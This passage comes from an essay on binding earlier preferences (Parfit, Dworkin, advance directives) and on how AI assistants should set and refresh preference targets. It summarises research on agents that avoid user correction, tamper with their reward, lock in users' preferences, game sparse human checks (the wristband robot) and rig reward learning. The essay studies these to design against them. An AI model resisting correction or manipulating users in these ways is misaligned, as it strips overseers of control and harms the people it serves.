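3. The young man considered his ideals essential to him. Losing them weakens the connection so much that the older man is, in a sense, a different self.
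4. The older man therefore can't release his wife from a promise she made to the younger one.

Parfit claims only that this view of identity makes the conclusion more plausible, not that it proves the conclusion. The wife might feel that giving in would betray the young man she married.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the argument uses one principle about promises but breaks another that Parfit also holds, that people can bind only themselves. If the older man is a different self, the younger one had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance. Parfit could answer that the promise binds only the wife, who made it herself. But its whole purpose is to dispose of what will belong to the older man, so this answer doesn't seem to remove the difficulty.

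Beck adds that the wife has changed too. After twenty years, she may be as loosely connected to the woman who made the promise as her husband is to the man who asked for it. And if the connection comes in degrees, the husband is still partly connected to that man, because he has many of his old memories and traits, and so he keeps some right to release her.

A further problem appears when the story is reversed. Suppose the young man is a convinced reactionary who makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and he becomes a socialist at forty. All four steps still apply, so she should refuse him again. Readers who wanted her to hold the young socialist to his ideals but not the young reactionary were probably thinking of the peasants rather than the husband's earlier self. As with Bob and Diana, two cases of the same form can call for different verdicts.

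### Shaping a whole life

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also thought that earlier wishes can bind, but his argument depends on the opposite view of identity. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he discusses *advance directives*, the instructions people leave for doctors about their future care. He asks whether doctors should follow a directive to withhold life-prolonging treatment when the patient, now severely demented, pleads for the treatment.

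He starts with the reason for respecting any choice that looks bad for the chooser. One common answer is that people usually know their own interests best. Dworkin finds this inadequate because we also let people act against what they themselves take to be their interests, as many smokers do. He thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. The argument then runs:

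1. Autonomy protects the ability to shape one's life as a whole.
2. A severely demented patient has lost that ability. The patient is still entitled to good care, but present requests don't carry the authority of autonomous choices.
3. A competent person may reasonably care how the last years affect the character of the whole life.
4. The patient is the same person as the one who wrote the directive.
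5. A decision that the person made while competent, and never withdrew while competent, therefore still has authority.

Dworkin accepts that this conclusion is austere. Doctors may be unable to refuse a patient's pleas, and may have good reasons to grant them, but he thinks doing so would violate the patient's autonomy. He also says that many of his arguments would fail if identity didn't survive dementia. In his view the doctor is bound because the patient is still the same person, so adding Parfit's argument, in which the nobleman's wife is bound because her husband has become someone else, can't strengthen the case for binding.

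The fifth step is stricter than it looks. Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. Dworkin would give him the blood if he begs while competent, even if the man is certain to be appalled the next day, but would withhold it if an accident has deranged him. Dworkin's test is whether the person can still take charge of his life, and a man who gives in to temptation can. By this standard, a competent Ulysses could order his crew to untie him, and the nobleman could certainly revoke his document.

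Dworkin later added an argument from welfare. Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* that Dworkin separated *experiential interests*, such as the pleasure of casual golf, from *critical interests*, which make a life genuinely worse if they go unmet. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he applied this distinction to Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He asked what doctors should do if she had once signed a directive refusing treatment. Because he ranked critical interests above experiential ones, he concluded that following the directive would be good for her as well as respectful.

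*Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* disputes that agreement and defends the older view that respect and welfare can conflict. This seems right for someone like Margo. One can think that her directive deserves respect without claiming that death would benefit a woman who enjoys every day.

### The contented patient

The law professor Rebecca Dresser makes the case for such patients. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten the death of someone who can still enjoy and take part in life. Her reasons, as she gives them in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), are these:

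- People often live for many years after a diagnosis of dementia and often adapt to a life they would once have rejected.
- People tend to overestimate how much illness or injury will harm their well-being, so a directive may rest on a mistaken forecast.
- Many patients have forgotten the values behind their directive, and their words and behaviour express different ones.
- Doctors and families have duties to protect vulnerable people as they are now.

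The point about forecasts is a strong objection to directives written by people who expected to be miserable, but it doesn't apply to people who expected to be happy and objected anyway, perhaps because they didn't want their lives to end without understanding or memory. Dworkin himself says that people judge poorly what would be good for them in conditions they have never experienced, which is one reason he doesn't base autonomy on such judgements. Dresser's last reason therefore matters most, because it applies however well the person predicted.

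Suppose the nobleman never changes his mind but develops dementia before he inherits. He has forgotten socialism and is happy in the family house. On Dworkin's view, his document stands because he never revoked it while competent. On Dresser's view, the harm to him matters, so she would have little reason to object if he lost distant fields he never thinks about, but much more if he lost the house. Dresser's answer seems better, because it lets his old ideals govern almost everything, except where following them would make him suffer for values he no longer understands.

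Defenders of directives have two further replies. The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* argues that respecting persons means respecting a life extended over time, with its memories and plans, and that attending only to quality of life at one moment threatens that respect. In *Avoiding Dementia Causing Moral Distress*, from the same centre, one contributor doubts that anyone would follow a directive and considers suicide before dementia sets in the only safe alternative. If others reason the same way, a rule meant to protect contented patients could shorten some lives.

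The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questions Dworkin's second step, that such patients have lost the capacity for autonomy. She argues that this capacity depends more on being able to value things than on being able to plan a whole life. If she is right, some patients can overrule their earlier selves, as Dworkin's Witness did while competent.

### Values that a person has abandoned

Parfit's later work also weakens the case for fulfilling past desires. In *Reasons and Persons* he asks whether people have any reason to fulfil desires they no longer have, and distinguishes cases by how the desire ended.

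- Some desires last only as long as the wish itself. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants to do so only if they still feel like it then.
- Some desires end because the person stops believing in the value behind them. Parfit thinks that the person can then rationally ignore them, unless they regard the change as a corruption.
- Others just fade. Parfit imagines that he spends fifty years trying to save Venice and then, gripped by a new passion, stops caring about it. He wanted Venice saved whether or not he went on caring. Even so, most people would find it hard to believe that he must keep paying into the Venice fund.

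In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper doubts Parfit's case for ignoring desires we no longer care about. But if Parfit is right, the middle-aged nobleman may ignore his old socialism when he decides what to do. By the same reasoning, the young nobleman may ignore the conservatism he expects to acquire. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotion but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that it would be irrational for the young man to give values he finds worthless the same weight as his current ones.

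So the young nobleman and his older self both act rationally, the first in tying his later self down and the second in trying to get free. Each can act on this conclusion, but it doesn't settle what his wife should do, or what an assistant in her position should do.

The exception for corruption might settle whether the earlier or later preferences should prevail. Parfit mentions poets who make worse and worse selections of their own work as they age. But somebody has to judge that a change is for the worse, and the older nobleman will say that he has grown up.

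### Choices that change the chooser

Perhaps neither the earlier nor the later self is in a position to judge. In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit discusses choices that transform the beliefs and desires a person would use to assess them. She describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who were parents. He had a child and became just as boring, but he was happy. Judged by his earlier standards, this was the loss he had feared, but it was a success by his later standards.

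L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't know what some experiences are like until they have them, and that these experiences also change what people care about. Someone deciding whether to have a first child, for example, can't work out how good it would be for them by imagining it. Paul suggests that people can instead choose such an experience to discover who they will become.

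The premises of the argument against binding, then, are that the earlier person doesn't know what the later life is like, and that living it may change the standards they used to reject it. Both may be true of the young nobleman, who has never run an estate. But the argument also weakens the older man's authority, because the wealth he wants to keep may have produced the standards he now uses to defend it. The argument also matters less for the young nobleman's decision than for the reluctant father's. The nobleman gave up the land because he thought the peasants had a right to it, and he could judge that without knowing what being rich feels like.

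People sometimes want to acquire values they can't yet appreciate. Agnes Callard calls this *aspiration* in her 2018 book of that name. A student may take a music class because she suspects there is more in a symphony than she can hear. She can't fully state her reason, because she hopes to come to understand it through the class. A teacher who held her to the tastes she had on the first day would defeat her purpose.

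Aspiration requires separating a person's aim from their first understanding of it. Suppose the nobleman wanted above all to become just, and at twenty he thought this meant giving the land away at once. By forty he has learned that the local officials would seize it from the peasants within a year, so he wants to revoke the document and hand the land over in a safer way. If his wife refuses, she keeps the wording of her promise but defeats its aim. If he wants to revoke the document only because he has come to enjoy his wealth, Callard's idea gives her no reason to agree.

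An aspirant can't say in advance exactly what success would look like. Someone who joins a cult in search of wisdom will also say at the end that they now understand what they were looking for.

### Telling growth from corruption

All these arguments require a way to tell whether a change in preferences was legitimate. The test could be whether the earlier self would approve of the change, whether the later self does, or whether the change came from learning and reflection. Two proposals from writers on AI alignment use different tests.

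Nora Ammann's essays on *The Value Change Problem* (2023) connect the legitimacy of a value change with self-determination. Roughly, a change is legitimate if the person could direct how their values developed and can still correct the result.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is unclear what aligning an AI system with someone's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict. It proposes aligning the system with the standards of a good assistant, which everyone affected should help set. Under this approach, when someone has influenced a person's preferences, the question is whether the influencer behaved as someone in their role should, rather than which of the person's preferences are right.

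| Test | A case it handles | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Would the earlier self approve? | The nobleman's growing love of luxury counts as corruption | A bigot who becomes tolerant also counts as corrupted |
| Does the later self approve? | The happy father's change counts as growth | So does Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories |
| Did the change come from learning and reflection? | Alice's doctor can change her diet legitimately and a burger advertisement can't | A parent's love for a new child fails, since no argument produced it |
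| Could the person direct the change, and can they still correct it? (Ammann) | A cult that cuts its members off from their friends fails | The nobleman's slide into luxury passes if he was free throughout |
| Did whoever influenced them keep to the standards of their role? (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | An assistant that shames Nadia into exercising fails | A wife who talks her husband out of his ideals passes if custom tells wives to protect the family estate |

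Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that the peasants and the wife in the last case had no part in setting the custom. The reply is fair, but it makes the test depend on a negotiation that has rarely happened. The test also can't classify changes that nobody influenced.

The first two tests fail because each lets one self judge the other. The others depend on how the change came about, so people can apply them without first agreeing on which values are better. But bad changes that people reach freely still pass. That may be worth accepting, because the alternative is to let somebody overrule a free change of mind whenever they dislike the result. The third test is the most likely to reject good changes and the easiest to cheat. The experiments on persuasion suggest that someone can change a person's mind with a stream of checkable claims while leaving out everything on the other side.

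### How binding works in practice

Medical rules on when an earlier wish stops counting often favour the later person. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets people withdraw an advance refusal of treatment while they have the capacity to do so. The refusal is also invalid if they have done anything clearly inconsistent with it. Many US states let a patient revoke a living will at any time, whatever their mental condition. Under such a rule, the deranged Witness would get his transfusion, against Dworkin's advice.

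At the other extreme, Dresser notes that some people want the United States to follow the Netherlands, where doctors may give lethal drugs to patients with dementia who asked for this in an advance directive.

Usually, though, there is no clear instruction to enforce. Dresser (2004), in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, reports that relatively few patients have directives. Most directives only name someone to decide for the patient, and those with instructions tend to be vague. Some nursing homes have even let relatives sign an "advance directive" for a resident who could no longer make decisions. Dworkin's argument can't support such decisions because it requires the patient to have made an actual choice that anticipated the present circumstances, and he thinks most people with dementia never have.

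Without a directive, doctors and relatives use one of two standards:

- *Substituted judgement* asks what the patient would choose if they became lucid for a moment and understood their condition. Critics object that relatives can pass off their own wishes as the patient's.
- The *best interests* standard weighs the benefits and burdens of treatment. In one version, only what the patient actually feels counts, such as pain or enjoyment. A broader version also counts what a reasonable person would care about, such as dignity.

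Dresser uses cases to mark the limits of a family's discretion. She would not let relatives refuse antibiotic pills for someone with mild dementia who still enjoys many activities and relationships. Major surgery for someone with moderate dementia is much harder to decide, because the patient may not understand why they are suffering. People often defend refusing a feeding tube for a patient who is barely conscious.

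Barzun (2023), in *Alzheimer’s, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority*, generally supports enforcing directives. But when a directive is vague, he would let the person deciding for the patient reassess the patient's whole life, including who the patient has become since developing dementia.

Psychiatry has the closest parallel to the story of Ulysses. In a *Ulysses contract*, also called a self-binding directive, someone with an illness such as bipolar disorder asks doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Dutch law allows such contracts. Washington State lets people decide, when they sign a psychiatric directive, whether they can revoke it while incapacitated.

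Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed comments on self-binding directives from 565 people in the UK with bipolar disorder, and 82% were in favour. Most of those in favour said that illness distorted their thinking. But the respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject, and approving of self-binding directives in general differs from approving of one after doctors have used force.

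The evidence on later approval comes mainly from patients admitted against their will, whether or not they had a directive. Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2010) followed 2,326 such patients in 11 European countries. Depending on the country, 39% to 71% thought after one month that their admission had been right, and 46% to 86% thought so after three months.

Later gratitude is therefore common, but many patients never came to agree with their treatment. People who had asked for compulsory treatment in advance would probably approve more often, but these figures can't confirm that. Approval is also weaker evidence if the treatment changed how patients judge it. The same problem arises when influenced Bob approves of his conversion.

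Dresser (2003), in *Precommitment*, considers precommitment a misguided way to control end-of-life care. The contrast with psychiatry supports her view, because a person with bipolar disorder usually recovers from an episode and can then use what they learned to cancel or rewrite their precommitment contract, while a patient with dementia never recovers to do so. Wishes about treatment also fluctuate, so a directive signed once and never reviewed may record wishes that were unusual for that person.

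### Which earlier preferences have the best claim?

An earlier preference has the strongest claim to bind the later self when the person foresaw a temporary state that would cloud their judgement, gave explicit instructions for it, and will be able to review those instructions afterwards. Ulysses meets these conditions, as does a patient with a well-drafted Ulysses contract. If the binding turns out to be a mistake, it ends soon and the person can refuse to repeat it.

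Alice's request to refuse her fast food is a weaker case. She foresaw the craving, but a craving for a burger rarely leaves someone unable to judge. Parfit might let the assistant refuse if the temptation were extraordinary, while Dworkin would let her cancel as soon as she asked. A refusal that lasts an evening seems acceptable on either view if she chose it knowingly, because it does her little harm and she can cancel the arrangement the next morning. Those reasons don't justify a refusal that she can never cancel. If her doctor's advice changes, the assistant should stop refusing at once.

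Stricter conditions should apply when a person permanently loses capacity, because they will never be able to correct a mistake. A directive should then bind if the person was well informed, anticipated the situation, reviewed the directive while they could, and left it in force. But it should not be followed if that would seriously harm someone who still enjoys life. This limit is the most debatable of these conclusions, since people who care more about their life as a whole than about their comfort will see it as a betrayal.

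Ideals have the weakest claim against a later change of mind that the person reached freely and while competent. The nobleman may revoke his document even if his reasons are disappointing, though his wife can still argue with him on behalf of the peasants. If he had wanted to be certain, he should have made his promise to the peasants instead of extracting one from her. Only they could then have released him from it, even if his ideals changed.

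## When should the target be set, and how often should it be updated?

The anchor time determines which of a person's past preferences an assistant follows, and each refresh moves it forward. A later anchor time gives a more current picture of the person, but AI systems will have had more time to change them.

### Four possible anchor times

The simplest time to set the target is at first use. Alice answers some questions while she sets up her assistant, and nothing the assistant does later can alter those answers. But they may reflect the chatbots and recommenders she used before, or a fright she had at the doctor's that afternoon. The set-up can also influence her, since the experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that an AI system that offered to complete her answers could shift them.

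A target based on what a person wanted before any contact with AI would exclude AI's influence on their preferences. Suppose a recommender has already turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist when he starts using a new system. A target set at first use would have the new system show him conspiracy content forever, while a target from before he used AI would protect him. However, few people have a record of what they wanted before they used AI, and people who grow up with AI never had adult preferences that it hadn't influenced. Such a record also gets older every year, and it leaves out welcome changes, such as the loss of a false belief that a chatbot corrected.

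Setting the target after a period of reflection protects it from moods and mistakes. Carroll and colleagues examine a similar idea they call *privileged reward*, where the agent optimises a single reward function that someone has judged to be correct, perhaps because it corrects for cognitive biases. But someone has to make that judgement, and a well-considered target can still have bad effects. Derek might reflect for a year, still choose poetry, and hate the life just as much. A modest version of setting the target after reflection would ask Alice the same questions on several days, without the assistant's help, and average her answers.

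Finally, the assistant could take a new target at the start of each task. Each target would apply only briefly, so it would have little time to become outdated, and the assistant could gain less by persuasion. Nadia's fitness assistant would lose points by persuading her if the task lasted only two weeks. But ordering a burger is also a new task, so an assistant that took its target from Alice's craving would order the burger, and she could never commit herself to a diet. Any influence the assistant had during one task would also carry over into the target for the next.

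None of these times suits everything an assistant does. It seems sensible to take Alice's taste in restaurants from the present task, but to take her commitments from a calmer moment and set a date for reviewing them. The designer would still need a rule for requests that involve both, such as an order for a burger.

### A simple rule for refreshing

How often to update the target depends on how fast the person's preferences change and how burdensome each update is. The following model illustrates this, but its numbers are not estimates.

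Suppose a person's preferences wander at random, so that changes in different directions partly cancel. The expected *squared* staleness then grows steadily, by $\sigma^2$ a year, and reaches $\sigma^2 t$ after $t$ years. Suppose also that the harm done by an outdated target is proportional to squared staleness. If the assistant refreshes its target every $T$ years, the harm over one interval is

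$$\int_0^T \sigma^2 t\,dt = \frac{\sigma^2T^2}{2}.$$

Each refresh also costs $c$, which covers the person's time and any disruption. Adding this to the harm and dividing by the length of the interval gives the average cost per year:

$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2 T}{2}.$$

Frequent refreshes make the first term large and rare ones make the second term large. Setting the derivative to zero gives $-c/T^2 + \sigma^2/2 = 0$, so the best interval is

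$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\sigma^2}}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.04$ and $c = 0.02$, the best interval between refreshes is one year. Setting $c = 0.02$ means that one refresh is as bad as a year with a squared staleness of 0.02. At the one-year interval, the average loss is 0.04 a year, half from refreshing and half from staleness.

The exact interval doesn't matter much. Refreshing every six months or every two years would result in a loss of 0.05 a year, only a quarter more than the minimum. Because the best refresh frequency grows with the square root of the rate of preference change, someone whose preferences change four times as fast needs refreshes only twice as often.

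The model assumes that changes in a person's preferences last. If their answers instead fluctuate around a settled view, as Kiley and Vaisey found for many social attitudes, squared staleness doesn't keep growing, and updating the target replaces one temporary fluctuation with another.

Errors in the new measurement create a similar problem even when preferences do change. Suppose the old target has an expected squared error of 0.04 after a year, and a new questionnaire has one of 0.12. Replacing the old target outright would triple the error. If the two errors are independent, the best combination gives the new answers a weight of

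$$\frac{0.04}{0.04+0.12} = 0.25,$$

which reduces the squared error to 0.03. A cautious assistant would therefore move its target part of the way towards Alice's latest answers, unless she had a clear reason for the change.

### Sudden changes

Preferences may also stay much the same for years and then change because of a new child, a new job or an illness. Suppose Alice's preferences jump once every five years on average, in an unpredictable direction, with an average squared size of 0.2. Squared staleness still grows by 0.04 a year on average, so yearly refreshes remain optimal under the formula, with a total loss of 0.04 a year. But most of those refreshes would leave the target unchanged, and after a jump the old target would stay in use for six months on average.

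Suppose the assistant instead refreshes three months after each jump. The refreshes add $0.02/5 = 0.004$ to the yearly loss, and the three-month delays add $0.2 \times 0.25/5 = 0.01$, for a total of 0.014. One false alarm a year would raise the total to 0.034, which is still less than the loss with yearly refreshes.

This depends on somebody noticing the event. Language models did badly at inferring new preferences from life events in Li and colleagues' tests, so it would be safer to let Alice report her new preferences herself. But she may also fail to notice or report a change, and a missed jump causes a loss of 0.2 a year while the old target remains in place. Occasional scheduled updates would limit that loss.

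It helps to wait a while after an event such as a hospital stay before refreshing the target. Seriously ill patients sometimes change their wishes after a stay and later change them back, so an immediate refresh could record a passing reaction. A delay also helps if Alice can request a refresh whenever she likes, because she can request one during a craving. Having her requests take effect the next morning would preserve most of her commitment and keep the target almost as up to date.

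### A refresh accepts earlier influence

The formula measures only the gap between the target and the person as they are now, so it doesn't account for how they came to be that way. If a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and then updates its target to match his new views, the target's measured staleness falls to zero.

Carroll and colleagues work out what happens in the extreme case, where the agent replans at every step from the person's current preferences. At step $t$, it chooses the action that begins the best plan for the next $H$ steps, as judged by $\theta_t$:

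$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_{t+k},\, a_{t+k},\, s_{t+k+1})\right].$$

At the next step it plans again using $\theta_{t+1}$. This differs from the real-time objective, under which the agent counts in advance how satisfied people will be once it has changed them. The replanning agent gains nothing by converting natural Bob, since it judges the whole plan by his present dislike of the content. What it does depends on the preferences it finds:

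| Person | Preferences when the agent replans | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Derek | Ambitious to be a poet | Encourages him |
| Derek | Unhappy as a poet | Stops encouraging him |
| Bob | Natural | Leaves him alone |
| Bob | Influenced | Keeps exposing him |
| Diana | Tired | Leaves her on the couch |
| Diana | Energised | Keeps nudging her |

Derek benefits from the refreshes. With the numbers used earlier, he spends one step as an unhappy poet instead of nine, for a total of −10 instead of −90. The assistant still leads him into the life he dislikes, because it doesn't use his later preferences until he has them. If giving up poetry restored his ambition, the assistant would encourage him again, and he could go back and forth indefinitely.

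Refreshing the target doesn't help influenced Bob, because he asks for more conspiracy content and that request becomes the new target. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about developers who periodically retrain a reward model, because a person who is locked in may repeat that they want to stay as they are.

Repeated refreshes can also hide a slow change in preferences. Suppose an assistant's side effects move Alice's preferences by 0.1 a year, always in the same direction. With a refresh every year, squared staleness never exceeds 0.01. After ten years, however, her preferences are 1.0 from where they started, and the squared distance is 1.0, a hundred times that maximum. A designer could keep dated copies of her old targets and show her the difference before each refresh. That might alert Alice, but it probably wouldn't help Bob, who would be glad his preferences had changed.

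### Agents that plan for a change of target

An agent may also try to prevent a refresh, depending on whether it takes the coming change into account. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call agents that do *TI-considering* and agents that don't *TI-ignoring*. TI stands for time inconsistency, the tendency of an agent with a changing target to undo its own earlier work.

In their example, an agent on a grid scores points by pushing objects into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there, but the agent's initial target mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user's square, the target changes to the correct one. The agent can also change its own target by stepping on two other squares.

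- An ordinary agent, which collects points from whatever target is in force, changes the target to reward both kinds of object and gathers both.
- A TI-considering agent judges the future by its present target and foresees that after a correction it would stop gathering rocks. It avoids the user, leaves the other two squares alone and gathers rocks.
- A TI-ignoring agent also uses its present target, but it plans as though that target would govern all its later actions. It neither avoids the user nor changes the target itself, so the user's correction goes through and it gathers diamonds.

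Suppose a task has ten periods left. If the target stays the same, the agent's work will score 10 per period by that target. If the target is refreshed, the agent will pursue something else, and its work will score only 2 per period by the old target. A TI-considering agent compares totals of 100 and 20, so it would give up as many as 80 points to prevent the refresh.

If the refresh depends on Alice's answers, the easiest way for the assistant to prevent a change of target may be to keep her preferences as they are. The refresh creates this incentive because it makes Alice's later preferences determine what the assistant will do later. If the target never changed, those preferences would matter to the assistant only if they affected what happens in the world. A designer who adds yearly refreshes to prevent lock-in could therefore give a TI-considering assistant a new reason to cause lock-in.

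TI-ignoring agents avoid this problem, and Carroll and colleagues describe their replanning agent as essentially the same design. But these agents don't prepare for changes. A TI-ignoring assistant might buy Alice a non-refundable year of meal deliveries the day before a refresh. It also has no reason to seek a correction. The agent in the grid doesn't avoid the user, but it wouldn't make a detour to reach them.

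Everitt and colleagues think the choice between having an AI consider future changes to its target when planning and having it ignore them depends on whether it matters more to protect the target from accidents or to let the user change it. For a personal assistant with scheduled refreshes, ignoring future changes when planning seems better, since the next refresh can reverse an accidental change, while an assistant that successfully resists changes may do so indefinitely.

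A developer might make this choice without realising it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that *Q-learning*, a common training method, may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents, because it calculates each action's value as though the best available actions will follow. Some versions of a related method, SARSA, may produce TI-considering agents, because they calculate an action's value from what the agent actually does next, including anything it does after a change of target.

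### Making the agent indifferent to a refresh

Another approach is to compensate the agent for the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, add a one-off correction at the moment when one reward function replaces another:

$$C = V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{old}}$ is the most the agent could have expected to earn from then on under the old reward function, and $V_{\text{new}}$ is what it expects to earn under the new one. Suppose these are 100 and 60. Without a correction, an agent that counts points from both would lose 40 by accepting the refresh. With a correction of +40, it expects 100 either way. If the new target were easier and the agent expected 150 from it, the correction would be −50, and the agent would gain nothing by hurrying the refresh.

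Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent behaves optimally by the old reward function until the change and by the new one afterwards, so, like a TI-ignoring agent, it doesn't prepare for the change. Their proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of the world, but a real assistant could misestimate the two values. The agent also has no reason to preserve the correction, since deleting it wouldn't alter its expected score. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full $V_{\text{new}}$ to make the arrangement more stable.

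Refreshes triggered by events need a further safeguard, because the agent may be able to cause the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a robot that hands out "over 18" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, and loses a point each time a human check finds that it assigned a wristband wrongly. Since humans check only 1% of people, the robot does best by giving everyone a wristband. This earns it about 0.99 points per person, compared with about 0.50 if it judges age as well as it can.

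Their solution makes the reward for serving drinks depend on whether the person *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's identity card. Handing out more wristbands can't change that, so the robot serves only people it believes to be adults. Similarly, Alice's target could change only after events that would have happened if her assistant had done only what she explicitly asked.

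Such a rule would make the assistant ignore some real events. Armstrong and O'Rourke say this method is unsuitable when people want to use such an event to control the agent in the actual world. More generally, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that designers can always make an agent indifferent to something, in the extreme case by deleting its whole objective, but that it is hard to keep the agent useful when they do.

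### Learning that the agent can't steer

Updating the target is also a way for an agent to learn what someone wants, and the agent can distort what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The child scores 10 with the goal of becoming a banker and 1 with the goal of becoming a doctor.

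Suppose the mother would certainly answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask, and Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy $\pi$ the agent follows. That is, for possible histories $h$,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the same must hold from any point in the history onwards. The child's process is unriggable if each parent's answer is like an independent coin toss, because the chance of "banker" is then one half whomever the child asks.

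An unriggable process can still be manipulated. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and normally the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. Either way, the agent is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

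Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, written $\mu$, and the agent's history only provides evidence about those facts:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The child's process satisfies this if the parents are sure to agree but the child doesn't know what they will say. Asking either parent then reveals something the child can't change.

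Armstrong and colleagues tested the difference in a small grid where the agent could walk to either parent, some money or a stethoscope, and each move reduced its reward by 0.1. They defined the mother's answer as correct. One agent used the ordinary learning process, and the other used a *counterfactual* version, which gave it the goal it would have learned if it had followed a default policy of going straight to the mother.

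| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent did | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walked to the mother first, though it knew her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoided asking and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

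The counterfactual agent was bound to do well, because its default policy led to the parent whose answer counted as correct, so the ordinary agent's failures are more informative. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent didn't ask, so it still counted as uncertain and credited itself with half the banker's reward. An assistant that decides when to ask Alice for an update could likewise put off asking if it predicts that her answer will lower its score.

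Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual method with an envelope. If an agent must maximise the reward function someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what the envelope contains. If someone will write the function an hour from now, the agent can write its own instead. If the target is what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again can't change it.

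If the target is fixed to Alice's first-day preferences, her assistant can keep asking what she meant that day and correct its first measurement, but it has no reason to steer the result because those preferences are already settled. A yearly refresh gives the assistant a year to influence the preferences that will become the next target. Uninfluenceable learning therefore still requires choosing an anchor time. The target must be something the assistant's actions can't affect, either Alice's preferences from before those actions or an estimate of what she would have wanted without them.

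These methods also have practical costs:

- Designers must settle the learning rule in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Alice's freedom to request a refresh therefore conflicts with a guarantee that her assistant can't influence the target.
- An agent that treats her preferences as a hidden fact needs a model of how they produce her words and choices. Everitt and colleagues point out that it can't learn this model from data alone, because it never observes the preferences directly. With a wrong model, it might dismiss a sincere change of mind as uninformative.
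- A counterfactual agent might ignore a real update that wouldn't have occurred under the default policy. If Alice became a vegetarian after reading a book her assistant recommended, the assistant might go on ordering meat.
- The agent still has a reason to gather information, and it might do so by interrogating her.
- Both methods can require a lot of computation.

In return, the agent can plan for several targets it might later have, which may make it more careful about side effects. For example, it would have a reason to avoid the non-refundable meal deliveries. Everitt and colleagues suggest keeping this advantage by using uninfluenceable learning in an agent that ignores possible changes to the learning rule itself. If the rule caused trouble, the user could replace it with one that adopted each new target directly, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

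Even this combination protects only the target. Nadia's assistant would still gain by persuading her to care more about exercise, however accurately it had learned her first-day preferences.

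## Can the objective be changed to allow growth without inviting manipulation?

Besides choosing a better moment to set the target, researchers have proposed changing how the objective scores the agent. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each either permits some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Three of the eight are meant to correct the faults of a fixed target by comparing the agent's effects with the inaction baseline.

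### Scoring by the preferences someone would have had

*Natural-shift* scoring lets the target move as the person would have moved if the agent had done nothing:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\mathrm{noop}})\; R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right].$$

At each step, every version of the person that could have existed by then rates what happens, and the formula weights each rating by how likely that version would be if the AI did nothing. If the user of the therapy chatbot was certain to question on his own his belief that friends who are slow to reply are angry, the objective would start to reward replies that question it at the point when he would have done so.

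It also helps Bob when he starts out as a conspiracy theorist. Left alone, he would be natural again by the second step, so his influenced preferences score the first step and his natural ones score the other two:

| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always expose | +100 | −100 | −100 | **−100** |
| Do nothing | −100 | +10 | +10 | **−80** |
| Expose once, then stop | +100 | +10 | +10 | **120** |

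The system exposes Bob once and then stops, so he recovers one step later than he would have on his own. An initial-preference objective would have kept him influenced throughout. But this works only if the designer calculates the natural course once, from Bob's starting state. If the system recalculates it at every step from his present state, the first step of each new plan uses his influenced preferences, so the system exposes him again every time and he never recovers.

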